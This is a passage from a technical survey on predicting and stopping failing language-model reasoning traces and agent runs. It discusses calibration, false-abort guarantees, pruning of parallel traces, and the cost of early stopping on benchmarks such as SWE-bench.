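The fixed threshold beat both older methods on every dataset. The paper highlights α-STOP's improvement of 3% to 42% over those methods, but its gain over the fixed threshold is only 1% to 14%. Even that gain may not come mainly from better timing, because α-STOP also uses the underlying evidence and a numerical summary of the text, which may simply improve the forecast. With only the forecast and the time as inputs, α-STOP was slightly better than the fixed threshold on four datasets and clearly worse on appointment booking (0.41).

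The average alarm time in these frontiers includes only cases with an alarm, so a monitor that rarely raises one can appear to raise alarms early. Baidya and colleagues checked recall separately for this reason. Accuracy counts a false alarm and a miss as equally bad, and hypervolume counts trade-offs that a particular operator would never choose. Once an operator knows the loss from each outcome, the expected loss at each threshold is more useful than hypervolume. As the team acknowledges, a better frontier doesn't guarantee savings, which also depend on what happens after the alarm.

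### What a single AUROC hides

Trace-level AUROC often uses only each trace's highest score, wherever it occurs. Two monitors can therefore have the same AUROC even if one gives its highest score at the start of a failing trace and the other at the end.

De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) show this in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, using repetition loops in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They capped responses at 4,096 tokens and marked where each loop began. They then set each alarm to flag at most 5% of healthy responses in a validation set. The table gives results for one model, Apertus, on 116 looping responses. The length rule flags only the last token of a response that hits the cap. The adapted probe reads hidden states from a copy of the model that the team fine-tuned to make loops easier to predict.

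| Alarm | AUROC | Alarms before the loop | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length rule | 0.9990 | 0% | 3,276 tokens after the loop begins |
| Repetition in recent text | 0.9983 | 27% | 230 tokens after |
| Linear probe | 0.9994 | 66% | 172 tokens before |
| Adapted probe | 0.9982 | 72% | 232 tokens before |

The adapted probe had the lowest AUROC but warned earliest. The length rule had a nearly perfect AUROC but went off too late to save anything. On the other two models, the length rule had the highest AUROC of any alarm tested. The probes' early warnings were less consistent. On Mistral, the linear probe's median alarm came 108 tokens after the loop had begun.

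This difference matters little if the alarm is only meant to save computation. The length rule's delay implies that loops in Apertus typically began around token 820. Stopping a response when the repetition alarm goes off would still save roughly 3,000 tokens, compared with about 3,400 for the linear probe. The difference matters more to someone who wants to steer the model away from the loop, because they need a warning before it begins.

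## Calibrating the forecast and limiting its errors

Choosing an alarm threshold based on expected losses assumes that a risk score of 0.6 means a 60% chance of failure. A monitor can rank traces well without meeting that assumption. For example, one that gives every failing trace 0.52 and every successful one 0.51 has a perfect AUROC, but an operator who stops traces at a risk of 0.6 would never stop one. The scores need to be calibrated at every point where the alarm might go off.

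### Correcting the scores at one checkpoint

A reliability table groups prefixes by their forecast and compares each group's forecast with how often its prefixes led to wrong answers. Here is an invented example for 1,000 prefixes, each 2,000 tokens long.

| Forecast risk | Prefixes | Traces that fail | Observed failure rate | Forecast after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 400 | 100 | 25% | 0.25 |
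| 0.50 | 200 | 100 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 400 | 300 | 75% | 0.75 |

This monitor is overconfident in both directions. If stopping a trace is worthwhile only when its risk is above 0.8, the operator will wrongly stop the 400 traces in the last row.

Temperature scaling corrects this kind of error with one number. The monitor converts a sum $z$ into a risk score $\sigma(z)$. Temperature scaling replaces that score with $\sigma(z/\tau)$, where $\tau$ minimizes the logarithmic loss on held-out traces. In the example $\tau$ is 2, so a score of 0.90, which corresponds to $z=2.2$, becomes $\sigma(1.1)=0.75$. The order of the traces doesn't change, so AUROC stays at 0.74, but the Brier score improves from 0.218 to 0.200. A single temperature can't fix scores that are all too high, but Platt scaling can, because it fits a slope and a constant, $\sigma(az+b)$.

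The Brier score rewards calibration for a simple reason. If a trace fails with probability $q$ and the forecast is $f$, the expected score is

$$q(1-f)^2+(1-q)f^2=(f-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The second term is randomness that no forecast can remove, and the first is zero only when $f=q$. A score with this property is called a strictly proper scoring rule. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) gives the Brier score and the log score as examples.

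Each checkpoint needs its own calibration table. If a score of 0.7 means a 50% risk at token 500 and a 90% risk at token 8,000, a table that pools equal numbers of both will show a 70% risk, and the score will look perfectly calibrated. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, found a related problem in probes that predict a model's eventual answer from the tokens of the question. On one dataset, probes on the earliest tokens did little better than chance but were about as confident as probes on the last tokens.

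### Scoring every forecast in a trace

Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, extend this to a whole sequence of forecasts. They apply a strictly proper score $S$ to each forecast $f_t$ and the final outcome $y$, then take a weighted sum:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,S(f_t,y),\qquad w_t>0.$$

The expected weighted sum of the forecast scores is provably best only when every forecast equals the true probability given the prefix. The default weights favour early steps and are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 in a three-step run. Scoring only the last forecast would let a monitor output anything at earlier steps without affecting its score.

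In 201 runs on τ²-Bench, a tool-using agent built on Gemma 4 31B rated its own chance of success at each step, mostly at 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00. Applying Platt scaling to these ratings changed the AUROC by only 0.01 but improved the average log score by 5.67. Much of that gain probably comes from the ratings of 1.00, because the log score's penalty for failing after such a rating is infinite unless the code caps it. The gain in Brier score would be smaller, since that score can't exceed 1.

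After the correction, the agent's ratings were only 0.008 better than always forecasting the overall success rate. Calibration removed the overconfidence, but it couldn't add information about which runs would fail.

### Predictable drift reveals an error

Let $r_t$ be the true probability of failure given everything in the prefix at step $t$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[r_{t+1}\mid\text{prefix}_t]=r_t,$$

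because averaging the risk over all possible next steps gives the risk now. Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale. In the pen trace the risk score is 0.30 after step 2 and 0.45 after the model drops the 6. If the model drops the 6 27% of the time, the score after a correct expansion should average about 0.24, since 0.27 × 0.45 + 0.73 × 0.24 is about 0.30.

Individual scores can therefore jump, but the direction should be unpredictable. If traces with a score of 0.30 at token 1,000 average 0.40 at token 2,000, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, and the builder can find this out without grading any answers. The average must include traces that finish between those two points, using their last score. Short traces are more often right, so leaving them out would raise the average risk even for a perfect monitor.

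Testing whether scores drift predictably between checkpoints can catch errors that reliability tables miss. Suppose a monitor gives half its traces a score of 0.2 and half 0.8 at the first checkpoint, then gives all of them 0.5 at the second. The scores can be perfectly calibrated at both checkpoints, yet every 0.2 predictably rises to 0.5 because the second forecast ignores evidence that the first one used. Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it, since a monitor that always outputs 0.9 passes no matter how often the traces end wrong.

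He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied the test to the opinions that models express while reasoning about forecasting questions, debates over values and reviews of academic papers. A judge model rated the opinion at the start and end of the reasoning as a number $b$ between 0 and 1. The team then fitted

$$b_{\text{end}}-b_{\text{start}}=\beta_1 b_{\text{start}}+\beta_0+\varepsilon.$$

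The slope $\beta_1$ should be zero. It was often positive, meaning that models tended to move further towards the side they had started on. Where the true outcome was known, larger slopes went with worse Brier scores. Random errors in the first rating can't explain the positive slopes, because they would push the slope below zero. The slope misses a drift that moves every opinion by the same amount, which appears in $\beta_0$ instead.

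Checking only the start and the end can also hide where the drift occurs. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) tracked Llama-3.1-8B's predictions over sequences it generated for commonsense questions and found that most of the drift came early.

### Keeping the limit over many checks

Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm, but a forecast that is calibrated given all its inputs so far offers some protection. Of the traces that ever reach a score of 0.90, at least 90% will fail, regardless of which check they reach it at.

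Such a forecast also limits the false-alarm rate. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, show how for tool-using agents. They compare how likely the scores so far would be in a failing run and in a successful one. If $\pi$ is the overall failure rate, this ratio is

$$M_t=\frac{p(\text{scores so far}\mid\text{failure})}{p(\text{scores so far}\mid\text{success})}=\frac{r_t/(1-r_t)}{\pi/(1-\pi)},$$

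where $r_t$ is now the probability of failure given the scores so far. Among runs that will succeed, $M_t$ starts at 1 and doesn't rise on average. A result known as Ville's inequality then guarantees that at most 5% of these runs ever reach $M_t=20$, however many checks there are. With a failure rate of 40%, a ratio of 20 corresponds to a risk of 0.93. With a failure rate of 20%, it corresponds to 0.83.

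The guarantee holds only if the ratio is exact, but Sadhuka and colleagues have to estimate it. They therefore replace the threshold of 20 with one based on the highest ratio in each successful calibration run, as *PrefixGuard* does with risk scores, and add a margin for the sample size. Across six datasets, this threshold controlled false alarms better and caught more failures than thresholds on the raw or calibrated scores.

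### How many false aborts a calibration set allows

A false abort happens when a false alarm makes the system stop a trace that would have succeeded. Suppose an operator wants to abort at most 5% of the traces that would succeed. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives a method that assumes every possible threshold exceeds this limit until the data show otherwise.

1. Choose a confidence level, here 95%.
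2. Run the model on new problems, let every trace finish, and keep 500 traces that end right.
3. List the candidate thresholds in advance, strictest first: 0.99, 0.98 and so on.
4. For each threshold, count the traces $k$ that would set off the alarm at any check.
5. Calculate the probability of so few false aborts if the true rate were exactly 5%:

$$p=\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{500}{j}0.05^{\,j}\,0.95^{\,500-j}.$$

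6. Go down the list while $p$ is at most 0.05, and use the last threshold that passes.

The threshold passes with 16 false aborts, which give a $p$ of 0.034, but fails with 17, which give 0.056. The calibration traces can therefore contain at most 16 false aborts, or 3.2%, although the limit is 5%. Without the fixed order, an operator who tested 100 thresholds could require $p$ to be at most 0.0005 for each, which would allow only 10 false aborts.

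Conformal risk control, from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, is less strict. It picks the lowest threshold for which

$$\frac{k+1}{500+1}\le 0.05.$$

The extra 1 counts the next trace as a false abort, whatever its outcome. This allows 24 false aborts, but the guarantee is weaker. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the 5% limit applies to an average over both the calibration data and the new trace. An unlucky calibration set can therefore produce a threshold whose false-abort rate exceeds 5%.

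| | Learn-then-Test | Conformal risk control |
|---|---|---|
| False aborts allowed among 500 successes | 16 | 24 |
| Guarantee | The rate is at most 5%, with 95% confidence | The rate is at most 5% on average over calibration sets |
| Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% | 3.4% | About 47% |

The last row assumes that the threshold can take any value. When conformal risk control exceeds the limit in this example, it usually does so by less than one percentage point. Its weaker guarantee may be enough for an operator who recalibrates often, but an operator who keeps the same threshold for months has more reason to use Learn-then-Test.

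Conformal risk control also requires that a stricter threshold never increase the loss. False aborts meet this condition, since raising the threshold can't flag more traces. A rule that stops the model and returns its trial answer may not meet it, because the trial answer can be right at token 512, wrong at token 768 and right again at the end. Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, found that measured risk went both up and down when they stopped a model's computation at an early layer, so they used Learn-then-Test. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces the condition with a stability requirement on the procedure.

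### One threshold for success, another for failure

Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Thinking*, use two thresholds on the same confidence signal. The model stops and answers when its confidence is high enough, and it gives up when its confidence is too low for the number of tokens it has used. The lower threshold rises during the trace:

$$\lambda_-(t)=l+\frac{u-l}{1+e^{-c(\omega_t-sB)}}.$$

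Here $\omega_t$ is the number of tokens so far and $B$ is the token budget. The threshold rises from about $l$ to about $u$, where $c$ sets how steep the rise is and $s$ sets where in the budget it happens. With $l=0$, $u=0.9$ and $s=0.5$, a trace halfway through its budget needs a confidence above 0.45 to continue. The rising threshold stops traces that fail to gain confidence, as well as the traces a constant lower threshold would stop because they lose it.

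The benefit of each threshold depends on how many of the questions the model can solve. The team mixed competition maths with graduate-level science questions. When the model could solve three quarters of them within its budget, the upper threshold provided most of the savings. When it could solve only half or a quarter, confidence never reached the upper threshold in many traces, and they ran until the budget was used up. Adding the lower threshold then saved tokens at similar accuracy.

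A 5% limit on the loss from giving up can allow the rule to give up wrongly on more than 5% of questions, because the loss is the share of the current and later trial answers that are right. If the model gives up with ten trial answers left, counting the current one, and only the last two are right, the loss is 0.2, although the trace would have ended right.

To allow for a small sample, Wang and colleagues add $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ to the measured error rate, where $1-\delta$ is the confidence level and $n$ the number of calibration questions. At 95% confidence this adds 0.055 for 500 questions, so even a rule with no errors would fail a 5% limit. It would need 600 questions to pass, compared with 59 under the exact binomial calculation.

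The main test used only 50 calibration questions, for which the same formula gives a margin of 0.17. In individual trials, the error rate on new questions often exceeded the target without the correction. Applying the correction consistently kept the rate below the target, which is unsurprising given such a large margin. The correction is also valid only for a rule chosen in advance, but the team searched over many signals and thresholds without adjusting for the search.

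### When a learned stopping rule pays

A simpler policy is to cut every trace off after the same number of tokens and ask for an answer. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) compares this static budget with a learned rule on 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The rule is a logistic regression on eight features, including the confidence and stability of up to 14 trial answers.

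They used Learn-then-Test to set a 5% limit on the share of all questions that the model gets wrong only because it stopped early. A model that solves 60% of questions when it always finishes could therefore lose up to one in twelve of its correct answers.

On average, the learned rule saved 22.7% of generated tokens and the static budget 20.5%. The learned rule was ahead by 10 to 17 points on maths problems with the Qwen3 models, but the static budget was ahead by 4 to 14 points on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Its advantage there comes from questions that the model would get wrong anyway, where stopping early can't lose a correct answer. These made up 18% to 41% of MMLU-Pro but only 3% to 8% of the Qwen3 maths results.

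These figures apply only if each trial answer can reuse the model's stored computation. Otherwise the operator must resend the question and the reasoning so far twice, once to get the trial answer and once to resume the reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3-32B reasons for 1,060 tokens about two people's ages, and its first seven trial answers are 99, 99, 112, 119, 109, 109 and 109, of which the last three are correct.

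Stopping at the sixth trial answer, after 768 tokens, requires generating 796 tokens in total, compared with 1,065 if the model finishes. With a 50-token prompt, it also requires resending about 3,900 tokens. If a resent token costs a quarter as much as a generated one, stopping early is 66% more expensive than letting the model finish.

The same effect appears in the overall savings for Qwen3-32B:

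| Price of a resent token, relative to a generated one | GSM8K (grade-school maths): budget, learned rule | MMLU-Pro: budget, learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (stored computation) | 33.6%, 50.6% | 33.4%, 19.2% |
| 0.025 (discounted resending) | 32.6%, 44.5% | 32.6%, 5.3% |
| 0.25 (full input price) | 23.6%, 0% | 25.5%, 0% |

A probe on hidden states avoids most of this cost because it needs only one trial answer, when it stops the reasoning. Dong and colleagues tested one on Qwen3-8B. On a set of maths problems, it saved 14.1% when resending was free, far less than the learned rule's 25.2%. At the highest price in the table, it saved 9.5%, compared with 7.1% for the static budget and nothing for the learned rule. On MMLU-Pro, the probe saved less than the static budget at both prices.

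The safest approach is to test both policies on calibration data from the actual workload and use the one that passes, or the one that needs less compute if both pass. This approach fell at most 11.6 points short of the better policy, while committing to one policy in advance fell up to 27.4 points short.

### What breaks the guarantees

Learn-then-Test assumes that the calibration traces are independent draws from the same distribution as future ones, so ten attempts at each of 50 problems don't count as 500 independent traces. Conformal risk control needs only exchangeability, meaning the order of the calibration and new examples carries no information. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) adds that any trained model behind the loss must stay fixed. The old threshold loses its guarantee after a change of model or prompt, which can change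 both the traces and their scores, or after further training, which can distort the model's confidence.

Stopping policies can far exceed their loss limit when the task changes. When Dong and colleagues moved policies between benchmarks without recalibrating them, both the static budget and the learned rule exceeded the 5% limit in 18 of 44 transfers. With Qwen3-8B, a budget set on grade-school maths lost 22.6% of questions on harder maths. Nearly all the violations occurred in transfers from tasks with short traces to tasks with long ones. Recalibrating on the new task brought the average loss back under 5% in all 44 transfers. Wang and colleagues' lower threshold also became unreliable when they calibrated it on short traces and used it on long ones.

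Even when the assumptions hold, the limit applies to the workload as a whole. If all 16 false aborts in the earlier example fall on the 50 hardest problems that the model would otherwise have solved, the model loses 32% of its successes on those problems. This is likely if the monitor mostly detects difficulty.

Once the alarm starts stopping traces, the operator can't see how they would have ended and loses the data needed to check the alarm. Raghu and colleagues can score runs that hit a fixed step limit, but their method doesn't cover runs that a monitor stopped because they looked likely to fail. The operator therefore has to let a random sample of traces finish even if the alarm flags them. To confirm a 5% limit on false aborts with 95% confidence, the sample needs at least 59 successes, and if it has only 59, the alarm must have flagged none of them.

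## Stopping, pruning and restarting: what an earlier alarm saves

A calibrated forecast gives the probability that a trace will end in a correct answer. The decision to abandon the trace also depends on what else could be done with the tokens it would still use, such as making a fresh attempt at the same problem.

### The break-even rule

Suppose an operator can check answers, for example by running tests on code, and can keep trying until one passes. A fresh attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and takes $c$ tokens on average, so a success takes $1/p$ attempts, or $c/p$ tokens. Now take a partly written trace with continuation value $V_t$ and an expected $R_t$ tokens still to come. Abandoning it means paying $c/p$ for a success from scratch. Continuing means paying $R_t$ and then, if the trace fails, $c/p$ as well. Abandoning is cheaper when

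$$\frac{c}{p}<R_t+(1-V_t)\frac{c}{p},\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad\frac{V_t}{R_t}<\frac{p}{c}.$$

The operator should therefore stop a trace if its chance of success per remaining token is below that of a fresh attempt. The tokens already written don't matter, because stopping can't recover them. If a fresh attempt takes 20,000 tokens, these are the continuation values below which stopping pays:

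| Chance that a fresh attempt succeeds | 15,000 tokens left | 5,000 tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.025 |

Weaker evidence is enough to justify stopping when the alarm comes earlier. In the first row, a failure risk above 0.55 justifies stopping with 15,000 tokens left, but the risk must exceed 0.85 with 5,000 left.

The table also shows why an alarm that detects only difficulty is a weak reason to restart. With 15,000 tokens left, a risk of 0.9 justifies restarting if fresh attempts succeed 60% of the time, but not if they succeed 10% of the time, because the new attempt would face the same hard problem. If the monitor measures only the problem's difficulty, its best estimate of $V_t$ is $p$. The partly written trace then has the same chance of success as a fresh one and needs fewer tokens to finish, so the operator should never restart.

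Difficulty can still be a reason to work on something else. An operator with many problems and a fixed budget should compare continuing the trace with the best use of those tokens on any problem. If another unsolved problem has a 0.6 chance of being solved with 20,000 tokens, the threshold for the trace on the hard problem rises back from 0.075 to 0.45.

Failing traces tend to run long, so the remaining length should be estimated for the flagged trace itself. If that trace is likely to loop for another 25,000 tokens, the threshold in the easier case is 0.75. The threshold also rises if the alarm will be used on the fresh attempts too. Suppose half of all attempts have a continuation value of 0.9 after 5,000 tokens and the other half have 0.3. Stopping the weaker half at that point reduces the average number of tokens per success from 33,300 to 27,800. For a trace with 15,000 tokens left,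 this raises the threshold from 0.45 to 0.54.

### Pruning parallel traces

Often nobody can check the answers, so the operator samples many traces for one problem and takes a vote. Pruning drops some of these traces before they finish. Because all the traces attempt the same problem, a monitor that detects only how hard the problem is would do no better than dropping traces at random, so random pruning is the natural baseline.

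In *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning*, Bi, Luo and colleagues (2026) started 64 traces per problem, paused them all at 2,048 tokens and finished only the 8 with the best scores. To score a prefix, they appended a few learned tokens, which the model processed with a small set of extra weights (an adapter). A classifier then computed the score from the resulting hidden state. They trained this scorer on continuation values estimated from 32 rollouts per prefix.

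The table gives the average accuracy of single traces on the AIME 2025 problems. Random pruning doesn't change this average in expectation, so one column covers both comparisons.

| Model | No pruning or random pruning | Pruning by token confidence | Pruning by learned scorer | Tokens saved by learned scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | 22.8% | 23.8% | 26.7% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 39.7% | 41.7% | 42.5% | 72% |
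| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 70.7% | 70.4% | 72.9% | 80% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 71.0% | 70.8% | 75.4% | 72% |

Over all 16 combinations of model and maths benchmark, pruning with the learned scorer raised accuracy by an average of 3.8 points, compared with 0.6 for pruning by token confidence. So there is a modest signal at token 2,048 about how the attempt will end, and the adapter helps extract it. In a test on the AIME 2024 problems, a linear classifier without the adapter raised accuracy only from 30.1% without pruning to 31.7%, while the version with the adapter reached 36.7%.

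The token savings come almost entirely from finishing only 8 of the 64 traces. On the AIME 2024 problems, the 1.5B model used 782,000 tokens per problem to finish all 64 traces. Finishing 8 traces picked at random would take about 212,000, and finishing the 8 chosen by the scorer took 204,000.

A higher average doesn't guarantee a better vote, because a vote among 64 weaker traces can beat a vote among 8 stronger ones. It is therefore more useful to compare votes that use the same number of tokens. In that comparison, pruning raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on the AIME 2025 problems from 84% to nearly 90%.

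*Hidden States as Early Signals* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes STEP, a system that prunes reasoning traces when the GPU runs out of memory. A GPU stores intermediate results for every trace in progress, and when its memory is full, the serving software normally pauses some traces until others finish. STEP instead drops the trace with the lowest score. A small network scores the hidden state at the end of each paragraph, and a trace's score is the average of these scores so far. The surviving traces then vote, weighted by their scores.

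Starting from 64 traces, STEP used 5% to 58% fewer tokens than finishing them all, depending on the model and benchmark, and accuracy was slightly to clearly higher in every case. But the gain in accuracy came from weighting the votes. The team also tried the weighted vote without pruning anything:

| Model and benchmark | Plain vote, all traces | Weighted vote, all traces | Weighted vote after pruning |
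|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 86.7% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, HMMT 2025 (competition maths) | 65.0% | 71.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, graduate-level science | 68.1% | 69.2% | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 8B, AIME 2025 | 83.3% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 8B, HMMT 2025 | 70.0% | 75.8% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 8B, graduate-level science | 67.1% | 68.5% | 68.2% |

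Pruning itself lowered accuracy by up to 2.5 points. The time it saves may justify that loss, but most of the saving has little to do with the quality of the forecast. On HMMT 2025, the 8B model's unpruned traces spent 1,526 seconds per problem waiting for memory and 1,256 seconds generating text. STEP eliminated the wait and cut generation to 1,024 seconds, so 87% of the time saved came from freeing memory. Dropping random traces at the same moments should eliminate the wait just as well. The main results include no purely random baseline. The closest is Slim-SC, which drops traces at random from among those that resemble each other. It was less accurate than STEP throughout, but it differs in both which traces it drops and when, so the comparison can't isolate the value of the scorer.

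### Stopping agents

Most studies of stopping a single trace use agents, whose runs are long and expensive. These studies usually compare early stopping with letting every run finish.

By that standard, an alarm has to earn back its own cost and the successes it destroys. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, express this as a condition on three quantities. Let $g$ be the share of the agent's running costs that stopping avoids, $m$ the cost of monitoring as a share of the same total, and $r$ the share of successful runs stopped by mistake. Early stopping multiplies the cost per solved task by

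$$\frac{1-g+m}{1-r},$$

so it saves money only if $g>m+r$.

The monitor averages the scores of five fine-tuned 7B models, which read the agent's last three steps at step 5 and every third step after that. It was tested on two collections of real software issues, SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro. Its thresholds were set to stop at most 5% of the successful runs in the calibration data.

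| Tasks and agent | Failures stopped | Successes kept | Change in cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.0% | 99.0% | −4.5% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 100% | +0.2% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5% | 72.2% | −24.2% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.8% | 91.6% | −30.6% |

On Verified, the monitor stops only six of the 119 failed runs, and the 4.5% saving comes from those six. On Pro with GPT-5.6 Luna, it stops 28% of the successful runs, far more than the 5% target. The cost per solved task still falls, which helps an operator with an unlimited supply of similar tasks, but someone who needs these particular tasks solved loses more than a quarter of the solutions.

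A more accurate monitor can cost more than it saves. Claude Opus 5 ranked Sonnet's failures on Verified much better than the small monitor did, with an AUROC of 0.75 versus 0.56 among steps with similar accumulated costs. Stopping runs based on its forecasts avoided 16% of the running costs, but its checks cost 45%, so the cost per solved task rose by 35%.

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses a much smaller monitor, FailFast, which has 0.6 billion parameters and reads the task description and the agent's last eight steps. At a 5% false-alarm rate on SWE-bench Verified, it saved 14.6% to 20.4% of the tokens of four different agents. A rule that used only the number of steps saved 10.0% to 12.0%, so length alone could provide more than half of the saving. The monitor's advantage is clearer after counting the stopped runs that would have succeeded. For Qwen3.6-27B,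 by the same formula and ignoring the monitor's own tiny amount of computation, FailFast lowered the number of tokens per solved task by about 16%, compared with about 7% for the step rule.

The largest savings come from *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The team put a linear probe on the agent's hidden states at each of the first six rounds and stopped the run if any probe's score crossed its threshold. A successful run has to pass all six checks, so they tried 46,656 combinations of thresholds and chose the one that saved the most while keeping the target share of successful runs overall.

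With a target of keeping 90% of successes, this saved 24.7% to 60.2% of tokens. The top figure is for Qwen2.5-7B in a text-based crafting game, and the best result in a simulated web shop was 54.9%. With a 95% target, the savings were 13.6% to 45.0%. All the agents were small, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The probes' AUROCs pool runs from different tasks, so the method may save tokens largely by giving up on hard tasks. Those savings are still useful to an operator who runs each task once. The team didn't test whether spending the saved tokens on retries would solve more tasks, and under the break-even rule, retries would probably achieve little if the alarm mostly detects difficulty.

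Detecting difficulty is enough when the goal is to estimate an agent's benchmark score. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) stops an agent's run on a benchmark once classifiers trained on other agents' runs on the same benchmark can predict its score. It also stops runs that look certain to succeed. This eliminated 13% to 26% of steps, and 89% to 97% of the predicted outcomes were correct. On SWE-bench Verified, agents' measured success rates changed by an average of 1.1 percentage points. A mistaken stop causes a small error in a benchmark score but doesn't deprive anyone of a solution they needed, so the classifiers can rely on which tasks agents usually fail.

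### When the tokens have another use

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* compares stopping with other ways to use the same tokens. EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs of programming agents under a fixed token budget. At each turn, a policy picks an unsolved task and draws one of that task's recorded runs at random, with the run's actual token use and outcome. The goal is to solve as many different tasks as possible before the tokens run out.

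A stopping policy goes through the tasks in rotation and stops runs that a monitor flags after five turns. An allocation policy never stops a run but chooses tasks by their estimated chance of success per token, starting from another model's success rates on the same tasks and updating the estimates as results come in. On 250 tasks, the stopping policy solved 17 to 49 fewer than the allocation policy, depending on the budget, and no more than rotation without stopping. With the monitor added, the allocation policy solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks, which is within the margin of error.

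The team then simulated better monitors to find how accurate one must be before stopping runs early helps. The monitor needed a within-problem AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens and 0.93 with 5 million, far higher than real early monitors reach. The smaller budget probably requires a better monitor because the allocation policy then works mainly on tasks the agent usually solves, so there are few failures to stop and many successes to lose. On another collection of runs, even a perfect monitor didn't help until the budget reached 25 million tokens.

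The allocation policy used information that an operator may lack: each task's average token use across all the recorded runs, and success rates from a second model for which mostly the same tasks were hard (the correlation was 0.86). On new tasks, an operator would have to estimate difficulty from the task description or a few first attempts. When the second model's results came from a less similar setting, the policy performed better without them.

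These results look hard to square with FailFast's savings, but several differences between the studies help explain them.

- FailFast raises no alarm in the first 20 steps, whereas the replay's monitor decides after five turns. The signal about the attempt gets stronger as a run goes on, and EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues point to this difference themselves.
- FailFast's training data includes intermediate test results. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the code at many points in each training run and measured how many of the failing tests it now passed. They also trained the monitor to rank successful runs above failed runs of the same task at a similar stage, which directly rewards it for detecting something other than difficulty.
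- The baselines differ. FailFast's tokens are saved relative to letting each run finish, so even a monitor that mostly recognizes hard tasks can look good. In the replay, a policy gets credit only if it solves more tasks with the same tokens.

The third difference may matter most, because FailFast also gains almost nothing when the saved tokens are used for new attempts. Wang and colleagues restarted Qwen3.6-27B from scratch after each alarm, at a target false-alarm rate of 25%. The success rate rose from 66.6% to 66.8%, and total token use rose by 18%.

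The reported percentages imply that the monitor flagged 194 of 500 runs, and that 80 of those 194 would have succeeded if left alone. Fresh attempts succeeded in 81 of the 194, recovering 23 failures but losing 22 successes. A flagged run had a 41% chance of success if it continued and a 42% chance if the agent started over, compared with 67% for an average run. At this threshold, the alarm mostly flagged hard tasks. Under the break-even rule, the operator should have let these runs continue, because they had about the same chance of success as fresh attempts and needed fewer tokens to finish.

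Restarting worked better when the agent could keep some of its work. In another version, the new attempt doesn't see the old conversation but can inspect and apply the stopped run's code edits. This raised the success rate to 71.8%, turning 33 failures into successes and 7 successes into failures. In the break-even rule, access to the edits raises $p$, the new attempt's chance of success. But the agent used 44% more tokens than it did without alarms, partly because the system lets a flagged run continue until its edits have settled.

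### When there is a deadline

The break-even rule is based on token counts and assumes there is always time for another attempt. With a deadline, an answer is useful only if it is right and on time. Suppose the model can write 10,000 more tokens before the deadline. A fresh attempt that needs 20,000 is useless, and so is a trace with 15,000 tokens left, however likely it is to end right. A trace with 5,000 tokens left is worth continuing even if its chance of success is only 0.1, unless the operator has a better fallback or a wrong answer would do more harm than none.

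Deadlines can also remove the answers that benefit most from reasoning. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5 decide whether to accept or reject simulated laboratory samples, and the system rejected any sample whose answer came late. Accepting a good sample earned 1 point, accepting a bad one lost 1 point, and rejecting was worth almost 0. With a 60-second deadline, reasoning first earned 0.123 points more per decision than answering directly, but with a 2.1-second deadline it earned only 0.005 more.

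To find out why, the team collected answers to 1,200 new decisions and applied the 2.1-second deadline afterwards. About 45% of the reasoning mode's answers were on time. On average, these were worth 0.05 points more than rejecting the sample, while the late ones would have been worth 0.25. Of the on-time answers, 96% had used no reasoning tokens.

Anyone who measures speed and quality separately will therefore overestimate what reasoning delivers. Multiplying the share of answers on time, $\bar t$, by the average value of all answers gives a figure that is too high by

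$$\bar t(1-\bar t)(\bar v_{\text{late}}-\bar v_{\text{on time}})=0.4525\times0.5475\times0.2002\approx0.050.$$

The prediction was 0.073 points per decision, but the actual figure for the on-time answers was 0.023. Comparing only similar decisions reduced this error but didn't eliminate it, and the error appeared again in 300 new decisions.

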